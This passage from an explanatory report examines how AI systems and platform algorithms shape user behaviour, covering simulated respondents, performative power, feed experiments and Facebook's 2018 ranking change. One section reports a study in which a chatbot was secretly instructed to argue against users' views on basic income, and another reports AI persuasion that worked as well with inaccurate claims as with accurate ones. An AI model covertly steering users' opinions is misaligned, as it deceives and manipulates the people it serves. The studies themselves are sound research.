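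The best survey model scored 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a simple model based on whether people said they intended to have children. The best model using official records scored 0.59. A language model trained on written life histories scored 0.57, slightly worse than an older method. Even a perfect model could not score 1, because conception and pregnancy depend partly on chance. Sivak and colleagues estimate that the limit for the survey is between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The competition suggests that a developer may learn more by asking some users what they plan to do than by collecting far more records of what they have done.

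#### From individuals to totals

A population can be easier to predict than its members, because individual surprises cancel out. If 6 million people each had a 15 per cent chance of having a child, and their decisions were independent, the total would be within about 1,700 of 900,000 about 95 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.0001 between any two people's decisions would widen this margin to about 42,000. A recession that affects everyone, or friends who influence one another, could produce such a correlation. The forecaster would also have to know that the average chance was still 15 per cent, which is often the harder part.

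*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested forecasts of this kind. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received more than three years of monthly data on American society and predicted the next 12 months. The 12 measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties and several kinds of racial and gender bias. Six months later, 120 teams took part in a second tournament with newer data.

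The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with those of three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds typical past changes), and a straight trend line. In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 measures. In the second, they were better on five, but their forecasts of polarisation had about twice the error of the trend line. The scientists in the first tournament were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data, although they did better on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation.

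The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to forecast, and the results might have been better in a calmer year. But a developer would most want a forecast when something unusual is about to happen, such as the release of a much more capable model. Teams did better when they used simple models, relied on past data and included people who had studied the subject. A developer should compare its forecast with the assumption that nothing will change, which was hard to beat here, as it was for forecasts of misbehaviour rates.

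AI forecasters have improved a lot since these tournaments. According to a July post cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), they have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events. This is good evidence of general forecasting skill, but predicting how people will respond to an unreleased product may be harder, since there may be no similar past cases to learn from.

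### Simulated survey respondents

A developer could also rehearse a release with simulated people, who, unlike the past users in a deployment simulation, can react to the new model. Researchers usually build a simulated population as follows:

1. They write a profile for each simulated person, often from a real person's survey answers.
2. They give the profile to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would. The instructions in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), for example, provide the person's background and earlier answers and ask the model to stay consistent with them.
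3. To simulate an experiment, they show one version of a message to some of the simulated people and another version to the rest. The difference between the average answers is the predicted effect.
4. To simulate a group, they pass each simulated person's messages to the others, add these to the others' prompts, and repeat this for several rounds.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used much richer profiles. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model simulate each person from the transcript. They compared the simulated people's answers to a long social survey with the real people's answers, and about 69 per cent matched. Real people matched only about 81 per cent of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the researchers put the accuracy at 85 per cent of what was achievable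 (0.69/0.81).

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper that led to a 2026 article in *Nature*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Memory of published results probably doesn't explain this, since some of the studies were unpublished, as *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes.

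A high correlation between predicted and real effects doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect although each prediction is three times too large. Survey experiments also measure what people say shortly after reading something, whereas *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) examined 276 experiments on behaviour in real settings. The paper's system predicted 78 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but it had more difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects on which a developer might particularly want a warning.

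#### Digital twins

Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting an average. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues used 19 studies to compare people with their "digital twins", simulated copies based on many of their earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less.

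This need not conflict with Park and colleagues' 85 per cent, because the two figures measure different things. If 90 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, even with no information about how people differ. It would not achieve a positive correlation, because its predictions don't vary with people's answers.

Inaccurate twins can still give a good estimate of an average effect if their errors cancel out, but the twins all run on the same model and may share its errors. Simulating a million people instead of a thousand would make the result look more precise without correcting a shared bias. The twins also vary less than real people, which is a problem for predicting collective effects because a fashion or a rumour may start with a few unusual people whom the simulation leaves out.

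### Simulated groups and networks

Few studies compare simulated groups with real ones. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments in which real people had decided alone, in a group of equals or as advisers to a leader. In one, people chose a response to an epidemic after reading about either the lives that would be saved or the lives that would be lost. The researchers had GPT-4o play people with matching profiles who discussed the choice, then compared how the wording affected the simulated and real people.

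For people deciding alone, the simulation matched all three experiments on whether there was a significant effect and in which direction. For groups, it got the direction right in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11 per cent of the time. The original experiments date from 2022, so GPT-4o might have learned about them in training. Discussion also hadn't significantly weakened the biases among real people, so a simulation without discussion could have predicted the groups' results about as well.

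Other work suggests that simulated groups differ from real ones in some ways. Zhu and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulated groups settled on an answer to a reasoning task earlier than human groups did. If the same happened in a simulated release, the population might appear to agree on a subject that real people would go on arguing about. Groups of AI agents can also develop conventions that may not exist among people.

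In 2025, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated a small social media platform where AI agents could post, repost and follow one another. Even without a complex feed-ranking algorithm, the agents formed partisan echo chambers, a few accounts gained most of the influence, and extreme voices received extra attention. The researchers then tried six remedies, including showing posts in chronological order. These brought only modest improvements, and some made certain problems worse.

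The simulation reproduced familiar features of real platforms, but many mechanisms can produce an echo chamber. The model's training data also includes many descriptions of people arguing online, which the model may be imitating. To find out whether the simulated remedies would work, researchers would have to compare their effects with those of the same changes on a real platform.

#### How small errors grow

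A simulation can predict people's first response to a change almost perfectly and still be very wrong about the following months. Suppose a new feature adds 1 minute a day to the time people spend discussing politics. People also respond to one another, so each extra minute of discussion in one week leads to e more minutes in the next. If e is 0.8 for real people and 0.9 for simulated people, the extra minutes per day are as follows:

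| Week | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Eventually | 5.0 | 10.0 |

A test on single messages would show no error in the first week and a small one in the second, but the long-run forecast is twice the real effect. Most of the evidence for simulation comes from survey experiments, which correspond to the first row and barely test e. People's influence on one another may also change over time.

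### Using a rough simulation to rank options

Defenders of simulation reply that it can be useful without predicting the exact size of an effect. A developer with 20 versions of a feature might be able to run A/B tests on only three, and a simulation could help it choose which three. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation this way, to pick out treatments worth testing on real groups. Researchers in Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* are also optimistic, because fairly crude methods have already given good results. One of them argues that social science needs tools that keep up with rapid changes in technology.

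Ranking options is easier. If real and predicted effects follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.85, a simulation will put two randomly chosen options in the right order about 82 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure falls to 56 per cent. A developer should expect less than 82 per cent when comparing versions of the same feature, because those versions differ from one another much less than the messages in 70 unrelated experiments did.

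Interaction can also reverse the ranking of two options. In the example above, suppose feature A adds 1 minute directly and has an e of 0.8, while feature B adds 0.8 minutes but has an e of 0.9 because people like to share what it produces. Feature A leads at first, but B eventually adds 8 minutes a day and A adds 5. A simulation that used an e of 0.8 for both would put B at 4 minutes and wrongly rank A first. The defenders' argument is therefore weaker when options differ in how far they spread than when they differ mainly in people's first reaction.

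#### Combining simulated and real people

Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated respondents too unreliable to replace people and study ways of combining the two. In one such method, called prediction-powered inference, the estimate has two parts:

estimate = average prediction for many people + average of (real answer − prediction) for a few

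Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of a large group would trust a new assistant with their taxes. It also predicts 60 per cent for a random sample of 1,000 people from that group, but only 45 per cent of them say they would. The second part of the estimate is therefore −15 points, which lowers the estimate to 45 per cent. The real answers correct the model's bias, and good predictions make the estimate more precise.

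The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track individual differences. With a very large number of predictions and the best possible weighting, the gain is equivalent to multiplying the number of real people by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers. At r = 0.7, 1,000 people would give as much precision as about 1,960. At 0.2, the average for the digital twins, the equivalent would be only about 1,040, which would hardly justify the effort. The method also needs real people's answers to the question of interest, and people cannot yet say how they will behave after a year with an unreleased model.

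#### Testing a rehearsal

*AI Behavioral Science* (2026) argues that simulation and prediction require different kinds of validation. Realistic conversations between simulated users might help a developer notice problems it had overlooked, such as people sharing flattering replies as a joke, but they would not justify a claim that 5 per cent of users will do so.

A developer could use Music Lab's method and run the same simulated release 100 times. If attention became concentrated in 95 of the runs, but on different topics, the developer would have reason to prepare for concentration but not for any particular topic. However, if the simulated people were too alike, the runs could agree more than real histories would.

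The developer could test the whole simulation by running it on a past release, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and comparing the result with what happened. But newer models' training data may include accounts of the public's reaction to that update. It would be fairer to register the simulation's forecasts before the next release, along with a forecast that nothing will change, and then follow real users for several months. Each release would provide only one outcome to compare with the forecasts, so the developer would need to repeat this many times to find out how far it could trust the simulation.

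## How far changing a system changes its users

Experiments on real systems avoid the weaknesses of simulated users because real people can react to the change. Researchers have run such experiments on search engines, social media feeds and chatbots. Some small changes had large effects, while some seemingly drastic ones had almost none.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a common measure for such effects. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in its users' behaviour that it can cause with the actions open to it:

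P = the maximum, over all actions f, of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- N is the number of users, and the sum runs over all of them.
- z(u) is how user u behaves now, and z_f(u) is how the same user would behave if the firm took action f.
- dist is the size of the gap between the two, and E averages over chance.

Anyone who applies the formula has to choose a population, a behaviour and a set of actions. The same video platform could have a lot of power over what people watch and very little over how they vote.

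For example, a chatbot developer with 1,000 users might consider two features. Feature A would lead 600 people to read 5 minutes more news a day and the other 400 to read 5 minutes less. Feature B would lead everyone to read 3 minutes more. The average size of the change is 5 minutes for A and 3 for B, so the developer's performative power over news reading is 5 minutes. But average reading time would rise by only 1 minute with A, because the decreases cancel most of the increases.

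An A/B test of feature A would measure only the 1-minute difference. If one user's treatment doesn't affect other users, the average effect in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on performative power. The true figure may be much higher, either because opposite reactions cancelled out in the average or because the firm has a stronger action that nobody tested.

A firm's performative power, P, also limits what it can gain by steering its users. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only fits its model to existing data will have a loss at most 4LP higher than the best it could achieve by also changing its users' behaviour, where L is the most that the loss can change when behaviour shifts by one unit. A firm with a high P can gain more from steering, but they point out that this need not cause harm, since the firm could use its power to help people or not use it at all.

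#### Competition and the cost of leaving

In one theoretical model, people adapt to a firm's algorithm only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. If a good ranking on one video platform is worth £100 a month to a creator, and a rival platform offers £80, the creator will spend at most £20 worth of effort a month adapting to the first platform's algorithm. The firm's power over its users falls as their alternatives improve, and it reaches zero in a simplified market with two identical firms. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power.

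This result depends on users moving to whichever firm offers more. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the movement to keep GPT-4o, argues that people with long-established habits of using one model may not have a real alternative, because those habits may not transfer to another model. Chatbot developers may therefore have more power than one would expect from the number of rivals.

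If users divide evenly among several firms, each firm alone can cause only its share of the change that a monopoly could, but all the firms acting together can cause the full change. Rival chatbots might together cause nearly as much change without any agreement between the firms, since the chatbots share many tendencies and errors.

### A measurement in online search

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power without help from the search companies. The researchers wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results each time one of 85 participants searched on Google or Bing. The extension took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange them, before the page became visible, and recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months.

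Google's top result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24 per cent. Google's performative power over clicks on that result is therefore at least 19 percentage points. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 points.

The researchers chose these changes because of a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, a decision that the EU's highest court upheld in 2024. Google had moved rival services down the page and placed eye-catching boxes for its own service at the top. On searches that normally showed such a box, showing the box and advertisements and moving the top result down one place cut clicks on that result by 66 per cent.

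The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not be typical, but the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. A more serious limitation is that the extension made only occasional, subtle changes. If Google put worse results first every time, people might learn to scroll past them or use another search engine, and Google's long-term power would then be smaller than the experiment suggests.

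Choosing a link also takes much less thought than changing a political opinion. Feed experiments come closer to measuring a platform's influence on what people believe.

### Three sets of experiments on political feeds

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with independent academics on several experiments. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). A summary of the study by IDDP, a university institute, reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms, saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and saw less uncivil content on Facebook (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

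Yet the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Two other experiments from the project, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, also left attitudes unchanged, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Garcia (2023) argues in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the project showed the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds.

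Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning the algorithmic feed on and of turning it off. In summer 2023, when X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before it began.

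Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33 to 41 per cent, and the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 20 to 25 per cent. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

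Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed one type of content instead of the whole feed. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in summer 2024 and installed a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week.

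People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a 100-degree scale. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Use of the platform | Attitudes |
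|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | Substantially lower | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | Slightly lower, not significant | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | Higher | More conservative on policy and news, but no change in feelings towards the parties |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts | No detectable change | Warmer towards the other party |
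| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile political posts | No detectable change | Colder towards the other party |

#### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between the Meta and X experiments comes from whether they added or removed the algorithm. Meta's experiment found no effect from removing it for people who already had it, which should be compared with the half of the X experiment that did the same and also found no effect.

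Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm continues to influence people after it is switched off because it changed which accounts they follow. The algorithm showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, including many conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. A chronological feed contains posts from every account a user follows, so the activists' posts would keep appearing after the algorithm was off. The researchers checked this for people who ran a browser extension that recorded what both feeds would show. Among those who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 per cent.

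Piccardi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their extension moved hostile posts down the feed even when they came from accounts the user followed, and this did change attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook altogether became less polarised. Removing content can therefore have an effect if users no longer see it.

The evidence for the explanation is incomplete. Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and may have reacted differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. The effect of switching the algorithm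 on was also estimated from only about 1,200 people.

A chronological feed also changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones. If the first change made people 2 degrees warmer towards the other party and the second made them 2 degrees colder, the effects would cancel out and the experiment would show no change. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only one type of content.

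The studies also measured different attitudes. In the X experiment, the algorithm changed opinions about current events but not party loyalty or feelings towards the parties, which may be harder to change in seven weeks. The platforms differ as well, and while X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, one that favoured both sides equally might have left average opinion unchanged. Findings from one platform in one year therefore don't show how much another can influence its users.

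### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a developer secretly used its chatbot to change people's opinions. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then assigned them at random to three groups for another eight weeks:

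- The covert group got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject would come up naturally.
- The control group got the ordinary chatbot.
- The overt group also got the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

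Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. But this explains only part of the gap. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. The covert arguments were also shorter, as the sentences about basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert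 conversation and 212 in a typical overt one.

Timing may also have widened the gap between the overt and covert effects. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas some people in the covert group had last read an argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations in the previous day had included a chance to raise the subject, and 0.06 among those who had such a conversation in the previous week. The effect therefore seems to fade quickly, though people who often discuss the economy may differ from the others in other ways.

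Even with this restrained approach, people in the covert group were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The overt conversation had about ten times as much effect on opinions as the covert one, and about twelve times as much effect on how strongly people felt that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A developer that wanted more influence would probably face a much higher risk that users would notice.

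The experiment is reassuring only about system prompts, the one method Velez and colleagues used. Training a model to persuade might work better. The participants also knew they were in a study and had used the chatbot for only a few weeks, so a service that people had trusted for years might have more influence. However, the researchers chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect a smaller effect on a more divisive one.

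### How persuasive a single conversation can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion under much more favourable conditions. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations about British policy questions or a charity with either a leading AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the subjects, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

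On a 100-point scale, the models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the charity experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation on another subject, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can provide. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, while the debaters wrote about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

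When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation can therefore have a large effect that mostly fades.

### Influence without precise control

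A developer can have a lot of performative power and still be unable to choose the result. Performative power measures the largest change that any available action could cause, but it doesn't show which action would cause the change the developer wants. To choose that action, the developer has to know how people would respond to each one.

Velez and colleagues had complete control over their chatbot and had carefully tested the instruction. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. Under the same instruction, people whose chatbot was supposed to argue for basic income also had more conversations that mentioned it, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot was supposed to argue against it.

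Before the covert phase, the researchers also replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction added, to estimate how often the subject would come up. These estimates were useful for predicting how many persuasive conversations a person would have, but not whether the person would be persuaded. The third of people with the highest estimates had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions did not change more.

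A system can also influence its users in ways its developer didn't intend. X's algorithm promoted posts that drew many more likes and comments, and it may have favoured conservative posts partly for that reason. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already prioritised right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The algorithm could therefore have a political lean without Musk's involvement, though later changes may still have been deliberate. A chatbot developer could likewise accidentally make its model more persuasive by training it to give longer, more detailed replies.

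The best evidence of precise control comes from Piccardi and colleagues, who changed people's feelings in the intended direction both times. They altered a type of content they already had reason to think was harmful, measured the outcome they cared about, and used a control group. A developer could do the same, but it would need to repeat all three steps for each effect it wanted to control, and a change that reduced hostility might have other effects that nobody measured.

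### From individual effects to a whole society

Multiplying an experimental effect by the number of users can give a very misleading estimate of the collective effect, partly because people may move in opposite directions. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. If 600 supporters and 400 opponents of basic income used it, and 5 per cent of each group changed sides, 30 people would stop supporting the policy and 20 would start. Fifty people would have changed their minds, but support would fall by only 1 percentage point. A developer that wanted to raise support would need the chatbot to argue for the policy with everyone, and most of its arguments would go to people who already agreed.

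The number of people an argument reaches matters as much as how persuasive it is. A rough estimate of the effect on a population is

share of people reached × average effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

If 5 per cent of voters had one conversation like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, average agreement across all voters would rise by about 0.65 points at first, but only about 0.1 points of that rise would remain ten months later. Voters may seldom have such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of conversations and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent. These shares could rise as people use chatbots more, and even a shift of 1 point could decide a close election.

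If two parties send equally persuasive chatbots to the same voters, the effects may also largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developer could then have more influence than either party, because it decides which positions its models will argue for.

Finally, these experiments miss most of the effects of interference. In the feed experiments, for example, users in every group read posts by authors who were still writing for the old algorithm. If a platform changed everyone's feed, authors would probably adapt, as publishers did after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

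### Effects that remain after a change is undone

Some effects fade without any action by the developer. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The conversations moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Together with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, this suggests that an opinion formed in one conversation weakens over weeks or months if nothing reinforces it.

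Other effects last because the system leaves behind something that keeps influencing people. An account that someone followed because of X's algorithm will keep posting after the algorithm is turned off. An algorithm can also retain what it has learned about its users, as seems to have happened after the sleep-reminder campaign.

To reverse such an effect, a developer has to deal with what remains after it changes the system. X could, for instance, show users which accounts they found through its recommendations and make them easy to unfollow. But lasting effects aren't necessarily harmful. People chose to follow these accounts and may be glad they did, so unfollowing them automatically would be hard to justify.

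Before releasing a feature widely, developers could test how much of its effect on users persists after it is removed. They would need three random groups: one that never gets the feature, one that keeps it, and one that loses it after two months. If 50 per cent of the first group, 54 per cent of the second and 53 per cent of the third held some opinion two months after the third group lost the feature, about three quarters of the feature's 4-point effect would have survived its removal. A test that only took the feature away from existing users, as Meta's did with its algorithm, would have shown a difference of 1 point and so understated the effect.

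## How users, publishers and competitors respond to a developer's change

The feed experiments changed what some people read, while the people who wrote the posts carried on as before. When a developer changes a system for everyone, writers, businesses and rival firms also have reason to change what they do. Their responses can weaken or even reverse the effect the developer wanted.

### Why a rule can stop working

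Suppose a platform finds that readers value 180 of the 200 posts with at least 50 comments, and starts to promote every post that reaches 50. Publishers then start arguments to get 50 comments on another 300 posts that readers don't value. The platform now promotes 500 posts, and the share that readers value has fallen from 90 to 36 per cent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

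Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a standard model of this behaviour, called strategic classification. A person whose current characteristics are x changes them to whichever x′ gives the highest value of

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is the benefit that the system's decision brings and c is the cost of changing. If promotion is worth £100 to an author and each extra comment takes £5 worth of effort to attract, every author with more than 30 comments will get to 50, and nobody with fewer than 30 will try. The platform could raise the mark to 70, but an author whose good post has 55 comments would then have to spend £75 worth of effort to keep it promoted.

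Some authors may attract the extra comments by writing better posts, which would help readers. Real people also respond less neatly than the model assumes. The model predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't occur in practice. If even a small share of people ignore the rule, there may be no stable point for retraining to reach. So a developer can be fairly sure that people will adapt to a rule without knowing how many will, or how.

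### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and sharing posts less. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passively consumed videos and articles. He said this would be better for users' well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article based on leaked internal documents, report that the company also had the less public motive of stopping the decline in engagement.

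Facebook built the first version of the new formula in just over a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. To choose the weights, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. The weights at launch were as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or share without added text | 5 |
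| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or share | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least about five different words. It could then multiply the comment's points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word insult would therefore earn 9 points (30 × 0.3). If interactions between friends counted in full, 20 such insults would earn a post 180 points, while a family photo with 100 likes and two significant comments from friends would earn 160 (100 + 2 × 30).

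The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and generally increased the number of daily users. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had become worse.

Publishers and political parties noticed which posts did well. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories struggled, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and found the same pattern at other popular publishers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts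 from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

#### The proposed fixes and the company's defence

Facebook's staff proposed several remedies. The most important was to reduce a boost for posts that the algorithm expected to attract comments and shares as people passed them on. In early tests, doing this for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric that had caused the problem.

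Facebook did adjust the formula in other ways. It cut the angry reaction from its initial 5 points, the same as the other emojis, to 1.5, and in September 2020 it announced internally that it would cut the value to zero.

Facebook said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). A spokeswoman told CNN that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. These are reasonable objections to the claim that Facebook caused political division, but they don't rebut the narrower complaint that its formula rewarded divisive posts.

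#### What the leaked documents can prove

The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, proposed and heard from outsiders, but much weaker evidence of what caused the change in tone. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. In Spain, insults and threats on public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but the conflict itself could explain the increase.

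The documents also conflict on how much time people spent on the site. Memos reviewed by Hagey and Horwitz describe a fall in time spent on Facebook, while a 2019 note in Metz's article reports an increase in time spent looking at the news feed. Both could be true if they cover different periods or parts of the site.

Facebook's experiments could not have settled the matter either. Before the launch, it tested three strengths of the formula on a subset of users, but publishers have little reason to change their posts for a small share of their readers. Facebook could have launched the formula in a few countries first and compared publishers there with publishers elsewhere.

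In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, an outside study, Shaw (2025) tried to estimate the effect from Meta's records of how often people in five political groups saw and shared links between 2017 and 2019. At the time of the change, the tendency of shared news to reach people with similar politics rose by an estimated 117 per cent. People who saw news that suited their views also became more likely to share it, and less reliable mainstream outlets gained relative to more reliable ones.

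Shaw's study is better evidence of cause than the memos because it compares engagement on Facebook with engagement elsewhere. However, the change reached all users within a few months, so no group remained on the old ranking to compare them with. The study also measures what people shared, so it doesn't show that publishers wrote angrier articles.

Another group of researchers compared Facebook with Twitter and found that, by autumn 2018, engagement with local Republican parties' pages had risen on Facebook but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. Meta called the finding "implausible" because the new formula had reduced the amount of public content, including posts by parties. This does not disprove the finding, because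 a formula can show fewer political posts overall and still favour the angriest of them.

There is fairly good evidence that the formula rewarded divisive posts, and suggestive evidence that publishers and parties responded by producing more of them. The evidence that users became more hostile as a result is weak, particularly since Meta's 2020 experiment with removing reshared posts found no change in attitudes.

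### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

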